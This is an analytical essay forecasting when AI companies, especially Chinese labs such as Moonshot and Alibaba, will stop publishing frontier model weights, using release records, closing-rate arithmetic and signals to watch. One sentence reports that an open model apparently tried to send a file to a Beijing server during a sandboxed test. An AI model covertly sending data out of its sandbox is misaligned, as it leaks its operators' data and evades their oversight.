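eWeek offers an explanation based on the new fees. Alibaba gives away a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, to attract developers. Those who grow and need the Max model eventually reach the $50 million revenue threshold, and then have to use Alibaba's cloud or negotiate a licence. This overstates how many customers would pay, because the clause covers only hosts and makers of AI work assistants. The closure of Qwen4-Max also counts against it. If fees were bringing in good money, Alibaba could have published the new model on the same terms. Either the income disappointed or Alibaba expects more from exclusive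 access, although three months is a short time in which to sign up large cloud companies.

The closure is awkward for the profit inequality too. Companies should close models that have a long lead, and it isn't clear that Qwen4-Max has any. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, cites an analysis of Alibaba's own charts:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
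| Qwen4-Max (closed) | 75.7 | 48.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 74.2 | 59.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | – | 67.2 |

On command-line tasks, Qwen4-Max was far behind a model that anyone could download. By the inequality, Alibaba would have lost few sales by publishing Qwen4-Max, but it may have gained even less. Its small models already bring it downloads and publicity, and customers who buy Qwen with the rest of its cloud are unlikely to leave because of one poor test result. A company can therefore close a model that has almost no lead if it has little more to gain from openness.

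*Open Weight Durability* predicted that a Chinese company would stop publishing its model weights once it overtook Claude. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which it said beat Claude Fable 5.1 on programming tests. This supports the prediction only weakly, because Alibaba had also withheld earlier Max models.

### Baidu and ByteDance

Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the change to the success of rivals with permissive licences. A closed model is hard to sell when free ones are nearly as good, and Baidu faced that problem before any American company did. Baidu has since launched newer models, including a preview of Ernie 5.5 Flash in November 2026, and a forecaster should check whether it released the weights of each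 one before assuming that the 2025 policy still holds.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its best language models closed and has published only smaller ones. It sells the closed models through its cloud and uses them in its chatbot, Doubao. ByteDance reaches a huge audience through its own apps, so it doesn't need to release weights to make its models known. It operates under the same government and American chip controls as Moonshot, so neither is enough to make a company publish its best models.

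### What sets Chinese companies apart

A shortage of chips for serving users is the best-supported difference. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing weights lets a company "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for. Chinese companies' choices mostly fit this explanation. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business and publish their best models, while Alibaba and ByteDance, which do have one, mostly don't publish theirs. Baidu is an exception, because it has a cloud business but published Ernie 4.5.

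Catching up with the frontier would worsen this chip shortage, since a better model attracts more users, and only more chips would end it. Alibaba plans to mass-produce two new chips of its own design in 2027 and expects to expand its capacity in 2027 and 2028. If Moonshot had enough chips to serve everyone, it would no longer need outside hosts.

Foreign customers' distrust of Chinese servers also gives Chinese companies a reason to release weights, because a business can then run the model itself or buy access from an American host. However, Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), thinks people vastly underestimate how many companies can't use Chinese models even on their own machines. Willison blames the secrecy of the training data, which prevents buyers from ruling out hidden flaws in the code a model writes. According to Stan, the Canadian developer Cohere said in October 2026 that an open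 model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

This distrust would persist if Chinese models improved, but customers would give up more by acting on it. A bank that avoids Kimi today can buy a better American model. If Kimi were the best model in the world, avoiding it would mean using a worse one, and some banks would use Kimi instead. They would still want an American host, but Moonshot could supply one under a private contract.

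There is less evidence for weak willingness to pay in China. Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute says that most model companies, open or closed, will struggle to break even soon, and that those with the largest following will get the capital to survive (quoted in Knews' *Kimi K3全面开源 打破闭源AI垄断格局* (2026)). That explains why a company would put adoption before income, but it is little evidence about Chinese customers in particular. Alibaba's prices are a rough check. Qwen3.8-Max cost 12 yuan ($1.70) per million input tokens in China and $2 abroad. If Chinese customers were much less willing to pay, one would expect a discount larger than 15%, though competition may hold down both prices.

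Overtaking the American companies would have a limited effect on a Chinese company's pricing power at home, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially serve mainland China and a customer's main alternative there is another Chinese model. A company gains pricing power in China by pulling ahead of Chinese rivals that release their weights, and none has stayed ahead for long. Moonshot had the best open-weight model in July, Xiaomi in September and Moonshot again in November.

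China's government encourages open models more through public statements than through direct funding. It has promoted open-source AI since its 2017 development plan, and presents it abroad as a fairer alternative to American closed models. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) said in July that such models would help less developed countries. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) praised Kimi K3.1 Pro in late November, 11 days after Alibaba closed its flagship model. Researchers cited by Meinhardt and colleagues find that the state has mostly created good conditions for open developers rather than paying them directly, although some local governments now offer tailored support. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state help before it became famous.

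This encouragement is the condition most likely to reverse if Chinese models passed the frontier. China loses little by releasing a model slightly worse than Claude, and doing so spreads Chinese technology, but releasing the best model in the world would also give it to American companies and armed forces. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says officials have reportedly already discussed limiting overseas access to advanced models, including unreleased ones.

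## Estimating when release will stop

A forecast of when companies will stop publishing weights depends partly on why they stop. If they stop once they take the lead, model rankings are the evidence to watch. If they stop when models reach a certain level of ability, when that will happen matters more. If they stop because training costs are growing faster than returns, company accounts are the best guide. The record up to December 2026 is too short to show which explanation is right, but each one fits parts of it poorly.

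### Three explanations for closing

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes the lead | Leaders withhold weights, and followers publish until they catch up | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Muse Spark and Qwen4-Max, both closed while behind |
| Models pass an absolute level of ability | Every company closes at about the same level, so followers close some months after leaders | GPT-2's delay, Anthropic's Mythos | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both far above levels at which others had closed |
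| Costs outgrow returns | Companies with the least income close first | New reseller fees, DeepSeek's price rise | Meta and Alibaba closed flagships, while poorer start-ups published theirs |

The best test of the lead explanation so far came in October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's model 55 on its main index at launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and the next closed models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, tied at 53. Moonshot published the weights 12 days later, as it had promised, even though the model ranked second on that index and ahead of every open-weight model already available. Moonshot's shortage of chips may explain this, because a company that can't serve more customers loses few sales by publishing.

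The capability explanation has a commercial version and a safety version. RedMonk argues that models became far more useful in November 2025, with new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that open-weight models reached the same level in April or July 2026, depending on what counts as good enough. If models at that level were too valuable to give away, Moonshot would probably have kept Kimi K3 closed instead of releasing its weights.

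The prediction that safety concerns will stop releases at a fixed capability level has failed at every level tested so far. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) finds that developers keep more components of their stronger models closed, but also that open-weight models perform about as well as closed models from earlier periods. The level at which developers close their models has therefore risen with the frontier.

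A threshold could still exist at a level that no open-weight model has reached. In July, The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* mentioned estimates that a Chinese company could be as little as four months from a model like Mythos. The first real test of this version of the explanation may therefore come in 2027.

The strongest case for the cost explanation came in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* cited Alibaba's closed models and GLM-5-Turbo, which Z.ai offered without weights, and argued that the companies needed money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Taipei Times (2026) added that MiniMax and Z.ai faced more pressure from shareholders after going public. If the cost explanation were right, these two companies should have been among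 the first to stop releasing weights, but both released the weights of new models that month.

Costs have shown up in other ways. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reports that MiniMax now requires a separate agreement from companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the delay partly to closed developers' better defences against distillation, and says the launch could slip into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

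Companies also face internal pressure to close their models. Moonshot technicians told The Strategist in May that their research team favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted closed models for their stronger revenue. The researchers have won so far, but more chips would strengthen the marketing team's case.

Access to computing power fits the pattern of which companies have stopped releasing weights better than any of the three explanations. Meta and Alibaba can serve many users from their own data centres, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai need other companies to do it. Amazon is an exception, because it has ample computing power but still released Ergo's weights.

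### Whether companies publish because they are behind

*Open Weight Durability* argues that companies publish weights because they trail OpenAI and Anthropic, and would stop or cut back if keeping weights private became valuable. The essay accepts that open developers are sincere, so their statements of principle can't refute its argument. It also doubts that Meta's Superintelligence Labs always intended to publish, though Meta's later account might suggest that it did.

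The claim is right about leaders. Since selling access to models became a large business, no company has published the weights of the best model in the world. Google published BERT and OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 when those models were among the best, but neither company was selling access to them. The leading models since then provide less evidence than their number suggests, because almost all of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each company was repeating a policy rather than making a separate decision for each model.

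The claim is much weaker for followers. Meta was behind when it closed Muse Spark, as was Amazon when it kept its Nova models closed. ByteDance also keeps its best language models closed, though it doesn't lead the world. Being behind therefore looks almost necessary for publishing a flagship model's weights, but far from sufficient. This limits the claim's use in forecasting, because every company now publishing frontier-level weights is a follower.

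It does support a conditional forecast. If Moonshot overtook every closed model, the chance that it would withhold its next flagship might be about 65%. If it has a 10% chance of overtaking them in a given year, this route adds 6 or 7 percentage points to its yearly closing rate, so most of the risk has to come from elsewhere, such as new chips or a need for income.

### How often companies have closed

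The record gives a rough rate at which companies stop publishing their best models. The table shows how long six companies near the frontier spent publishing theirs between January 2025 and early December 2026, and how many times each one stopped. It leaves out Amazon, which has been publishing for less than a week.

| Company | Years spent publishing its best model | Times it closed |
|---|---|---|
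| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0 |
| MiniMax | 1.5 | 0 |
| Moonshot | 1.4 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 1.4 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.3 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 1.0 | 2 |
| Total | 8.5 | 3 |

Three closings in 8.5 company-years is a rate of 0.35 a year, or a yearly probability of about 30%. The date of Alibaba's first closing is disputed. If its Max models were closed from January 2025 rather than September, the probability falls to about 23%.

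The average combines companies with very different records. Meta and Alibaba account for all three closings but only 27% of the company-years. If every company had the same closing rate, the chance that all three closings would fall on those two would be about 2%. That figure overstates the evidence for a difference, because Alibaba closed twice and the two decisions weren't independent. Counting each company once raises the chance to 7%. Even this may overstate the evidence, because people who search a small table for patterns will usually find one.

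The lack of closings among the start-ups is also limited evidence that their closing rate is low. Four start-ups would go 6.2 company-years without a closing 11% of the time if the true annual rate were 30%, and 52% of the time if it were 10%. The record favours the lower rate but doesn't rule out the higher one.

More data of the same kind would only partly help, because companies choose their own policies. A company that expects to gain from openness publishes from the start, so we can learn little from its history about what would happen to a company that doesn't expect to gain. Most open developers near the frontier are Chinese, short of chips and behind the leaders, which are American, well supplied and closed, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of nationality, chips and rank. The most informative cases are companies that changed policy while most of their circumstances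 stayed the same, but there are only a handful.

### Release delays in China and the United States

RedMonk finds that Chinese companies typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing or launching a model. American companies have often taken a hundred days or more, if they published at all. RedMonk suspects that early delays came mainly from safety reviews, that recent ones are commercially motivated, and that fear of distillation also makes American companies cautious.

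Individual delays vary more than the national averages show. Chinese delays have ranged from none for DeepSeek-R1 to about three months for Baidu's Ernie 4.5, and American ones from none for Ergo to about a year for xAI's Grok 2.5. The products a company was selling at the time explain its delay better than its country does. Meta and xAI published late, after they had newer models to sell, while OpenAI published gpt-oss just before launching GPT-5.

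Sales data show how much a delay is worth. The December 2026 version of *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports, using weekly OpenRouter figures, that a frontier model's share of revenue on the platform halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in a year, mostly because rivals release newer models. If the share fell at a constant percentage rate from the first day, the first 12 days would account for about 10% of the model's cumulative first-year share, and the first 100 days for about 59%.

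Those percentages overstate the urgency, because total revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year. The median model still on sale a year later earned only about 8% less in dollars than before. If dollar income is roughly flat, 12 days account for 3% of the first year's income and 100 days for 27%. OpenRouter's customers also switch models unusually easily.

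By either measure, Moonshot's 12-day delay protects very little income, while the hundred-day delays common in the United States protect a lot. A Chinese company that needed money could therefore lengthen its delay long before it stopped releasing weights. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro about 52 days behind the frontier, so it could have waited another 131 days and still met the six-month limit. Amazon met the same limit with Ergo by eight days. A forecaster who checks only whether a release is frontier-level would miss most of an increase in Moonshot's delay.

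### The arithmetic of everyone stopping

The chance that every company stops is much lower than the chance that any particular company does. Suppose five companies each have a closing rate of 30% and decide independently. After two years, the chance that a given company has stopped is

1 − 0.7² = 51%,

and the chance that all five have is 0.51⁵, or about 3%.

Companies can also stop for the same reason at the same time. Add a 10% yearly chance of a shared shock, such as a ban or a major incident, that stops all five. The chance of at least one shock in two years is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. In the other 81% of cases the companies decide separately, so the total is

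0.19 + 0.81 × 0.03 = about 22%.

Companies sometimes resume releasing weights after they stop. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 but published the weights of a later version in October. If a company has a 30% chance of stopping each year and, once it has stopped, a 25% chance of resuming in each following year, the chance that it is closed at the end of the second year is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 43.5%. Without any chance of resuming, it would be 51%.

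| Assumptions | Chance that all five are closed after two years |
|---|---|
| 30% closing rate, independent decisions | 3% |
| The same, with a 10% yearly shared shock | 22% |
| The same, and closed companies can resume | 20% |
| The same, and a shock can also end, with a 25% yearly chance | 18% |

All these inputs are illustrative. In this example, the shared shock accounts for 19 of the 22 percentage points, so halving every company's closing rate would hardly change the total. Anyone forecasting the end of all frontier-level releases should therefore focus mostly on what could make every company stop at once.

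Meta's return also shows why the definition of a frontier-level release matters. With Muse Spark Open, Meta returned to publishing large models, but the model was probably more than six months behind the frontier, so it doesn't count as a frontier-level release. It therefore shouldn't lower the estimated chance that frontier-level releases will end.

New publishers lower the figure further. Amazon had shut its advanced AI laboratory in July 2026, and Florian Brand says in Lambert (2026), *Podcast #21*, that nobody expected the company to produce a model like Ergo. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the number of developers publishing open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number making closed ones. Most of these newcomers are far from the frontier, but a forecast based only on today's publishers will somewhat underestimate future releases.

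### Replacing the invented numbers

The ranges below are judgements, informed by the record where there is one. Each is a probability for one year.

| Input | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A typical start-up chooses to stop | 15% | 8–30% |
| Amazon chooses to stop | 20% | 10–40% |
| A company falls more than six months behind or stops training | 20% | 10–35% |
| A company that has stopped resumes | 25% | 10–40% |
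| A shock other than a ban ends all frontier-level releases | 7% | 3–15% |
| China bans the release of frontier-level weights | 6% | 3–12% |
| Bans stop every company that publishes such weights | 2% | 1–3% |

The start-ups had no closings in 6.2 company-years, but their rate could still be above zero. A common correction adds half a closing, which gives a rate of 8% a year. The central estimate is higher because costs are rising and two of the start-ups now have public shareholders. Moonshot's estimate should be about 20% because it has the best open-weight model and may soon have more chips.

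Comparing profits suggested that Moonshot was more likely to stop than Amazon, because Amazon can earn money from Ergo through its chips and cloud. But the companies that have stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models were large ones with other businesses. These roughly cancel out, so Amazon gets the same 20% estimate, with a wider range.

Apart from a ban, the shock could be a collapse in funding or an advance by closed developers that nobody can copy within six months. The Chinese companies are particularly exposed to a chip supply problem that would affect them all. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that their frontier training still relies largely on advanced Nvidia hardware rented through partners abroad, a route the United States restricted in November. Amazon doesn't share that problem, so the restriction alone would not end every release.

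A Chinese ban is unlikely but possible. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, according to a Reuters report described in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026). But the heads of Chinese AI companies told Asia Society that they felt no government pressure to close their models. Webster expects officials to act only if they see a risk that they can't reduce in other ways and that outweighs the benefits of openness.

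A ban in one country wouldn't stop companies elsewhere. Interconnects argues that bans on some kinds of open models are impossible to enforce, because another country would train a similar model and publish it. This is convincing for models somewhat behind the frontier, which are fairly cheap to train, but less so for frontier models, because very few countries have companies that can make them. A disaster serious enough to make the Chinese government ban releases could also lead the US government to do so, so bans everywhere are more likely than if the two governments decided independently.

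### Forecasts by type of release

If the closing rate *c* is constant, the event has an even chance of happening within ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *c*) years. At a rate of 15% a year, that is 4.3 years from December 2026, or early 2031.

| What ends | Yearly rate | Even chance by | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical start-up's frontier-level releases, by choice | 15% (8–30%) | Early 2031 | Late 2028 to early 2035 |
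| Amazon's frontier-level releases, by choice | 20% (10–40%) | Early 2030 | Spring 2028 to mid-2033 |
| Frontier-level releases without reseller fees, from any company | 20% (12–30%) | Early 2030 | Late 2028 to spring 2032 |
| A typical open developer's publication of its best model | 25% (15–40%) | Spring 2029 | Spring 2028 to early 2031 |

The start-up forecast assumes that chips for serving customers stay scarce for another year or two and that investors keep funding start-ups. It covers only decisions to withhold a good model. Including start-ups that fall behind or run out of money raises the yearly rate of stopping to 32% and brings forward the date by which there is an even chance of stopping to autumn 2028. A start-up is therefore more likely to stop releasing frontier-level models because it can't make them than because it chooses to withhold them.

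The forecast for companies that sell complementary products is based on Amazon, the only one clearly publishing frontier-level weights. It assumes that Ergo's successors will also trail the best closed models, which Amazon already sells to its cloud customers. If Amazon developed the world's best programming model, the rate should rise to at least 40%. The commercial motive for releasing weights should outlast any one company's policy. For example, Nvidia announced a new open model, Nemotron 4 Super, on the day Amazon published Ergo.

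The forecast for releases without reseller fees depends heavily on DeepSeek. Lambert lists DeepSeek and Xiaomi's MiMo among the models under the permissive MIT licence, but Muse Spark Open, like Kimi K3, has a $20 million revenue threshold for companies selling access. Brand says Ergo's licence includes revenue sharing and an acceptable-use policy, but large hosts had appeared to owe Amazon nothing, so a forecaster should read the licence before counting Ergo as free. Lambert considers it crucial to learn whether revenue sharing works for these companies, because the fees could be temporary if it fails.

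A company's best model is the easiest to withhold, since the company can keep publishing an older one and still call itself open. The 25% rate comes from the pooled record of 23–30%, assuming that paid services keep growing and that more companies follow Meta in selling their newest model and publishing its predecessor.

These estimates also give answers to the three questions with fixed rules.

**There is an estimated 7% chance, with a range of 3–15%, that a twelve-month period without a frontier-level release by any company will end by 31 December 2028.** The last release before that period would have to come by the end of 2027. The chance of a shock other than a ban by then is about 7.5%, and perhaps four in five such shocks would last a full year, which gives 6%. The possibility that companies stop separately adds about one percentage point. A ban that stopped every company would void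 the question. Even at the highest shock rate in the range, the chance that all frontier-level releases will have ended doesn't reach 50% before early 2031.

**The estimated chance that Moonshot will have withheld a qualifying model for twelve months by the same date is 17%, with a range of 7–25%.** To count, its decision to withhold must come within about 1.3 years. At a closing rate of 20% a year, the chance of that is 25%. Multiplying by an 80% chance that its models remain good enough to qualify and an 85% chance that it doesn't resume releasing weights within the year gives 17%.

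The highest-scoring open-weight model on 31 December 2027 has an estimated 64% chance (range 45–80%) of carrying a reseller fee. The estimate depends on which company is ahead that day.

| Developer of the best open-weight model | Chance that it leads | Chance of a fee if it does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Alibaba or Meta | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Amazon or another company | 20% | 50% | 10% |
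| DeepSeek or Z.ai | 25% | 25% | 6% |

### Signals worth watching

New evidence changes the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A closing rate of 15% has odds of 15 to 85, or 0.18. If a forecaster thinks an observation is twice as likely from a company that is about to close as from one that isn't, the odds double to 0.35 and the rate rises to 26%. The sizes of the updates below are rough judgements of this kind.

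| Signal | Forecast affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot launches a flagship and gives no date for the weights | Moonshot's closing rate | 20% → 50% |
| A start-up takes more than 45 days to publish the weights of two flagships in a row | That start-up's closing rate | 15% → 26% |
| Moonshot gets enough chips to serve everyone who wants Kimi | Moonshot's closing rate | 20% → 27% |
| A start-up publishes the weights of a model that beats every closed one | Start-ups' closing rate | 15% → 7% |
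| Amazon publishes its next flagship's weights on launch day | Amazon's closing rate | 20% → 11% |
| Accounts show research spending growing much faster than revenue | That company's chance of falling behind or stopping training | 20% → 33% |
| Microsoft or Google agrees to share revenue with Moonshot | Fee on the best open-weight model | 64% → 78% |
| DeepSeek adds a reseller fee | Fee on the best open-weight model | 64% → 73% |
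| China's final export rules drop simplified licensing for open-source models | Chinese ban | 6% → 20% |
| An executive praises or criticises openness in general terms | Any | None |

A forecaster shouldn't treat signals with the same cause as independent evidence. If Moonshot acquires many more chips and then lengthens its release delay, the longer delay is only partly new evidence.

The most informative event on the list would be a company taking an outright lead and then releasing its model's weights. This would contradict the strongest part of the claim that companies release weights because they are behind. If a company closed its model after taking the lead, the decision would be harder to interpret, because the company might be protecting sales, worrying about misuse or following a private instruction from its government.

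### Common errors

Forecasters often extrapolate the lag between open-weight and closed models as if it measured companies' willingness to publish weights. In Dborin's example, a straight line predicted parity on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models could then handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Extending both trends would put open-weight models ahead in about 11 months. But Mozilla also observes that the gap resets with every release cycle, so this forecast would hold only if the resets stopped. Even if a forecast of parity were correct, companies might not publish the models that achieved it.

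A new version of a test can also create a false trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index in October and in the low 40s on a later version of the index in December, although the model hadn't become worse.

It is just as easy to mistake one company's change for a change across the industry. ChinaTalk declared in April that Chinese companies were going closed, and thought that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 wouldn't change the other companies' business reality. Within weeks, four Chinese companies had published the weights of strong models, according to *Four Chinese Labs Rewrote the Open-Weights Leaderboard in 18 Days*. Taipei Times, also writing in April, read the same evidence better and expected any shift to be gradual. Likewise, Ergo's release doesn't show that American companies in general have returned to publishing their best models.

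A ban and a lost commercial incentive can both end releases, but a forecaster should expect different things after each. Webster distinguishes the two and thinks Alibaba withheld a Qwen model in the spring for business reasons, not because of government pressure. If China lifted a ban, Moonshot might publish again within weeks. But if Moonshot had stopped releasing weights because customers were paying well for exclusive access, it would have little reason to resume until a rival published an equally good model.

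Delays cause false alarms, like the one AI Productivity raised over the Chinese pauses of April 2026. GLM-5.5 could cause another in early 2027. Z.ai hadn't finished training it by late November, so its absence is evidence about chips and distillation, not about Z.ai's willingness to publish. It would be evidence of a refusal only if Z.ai started selling access to the finished model and then missed a promised release date for the weights or declined to set a date.
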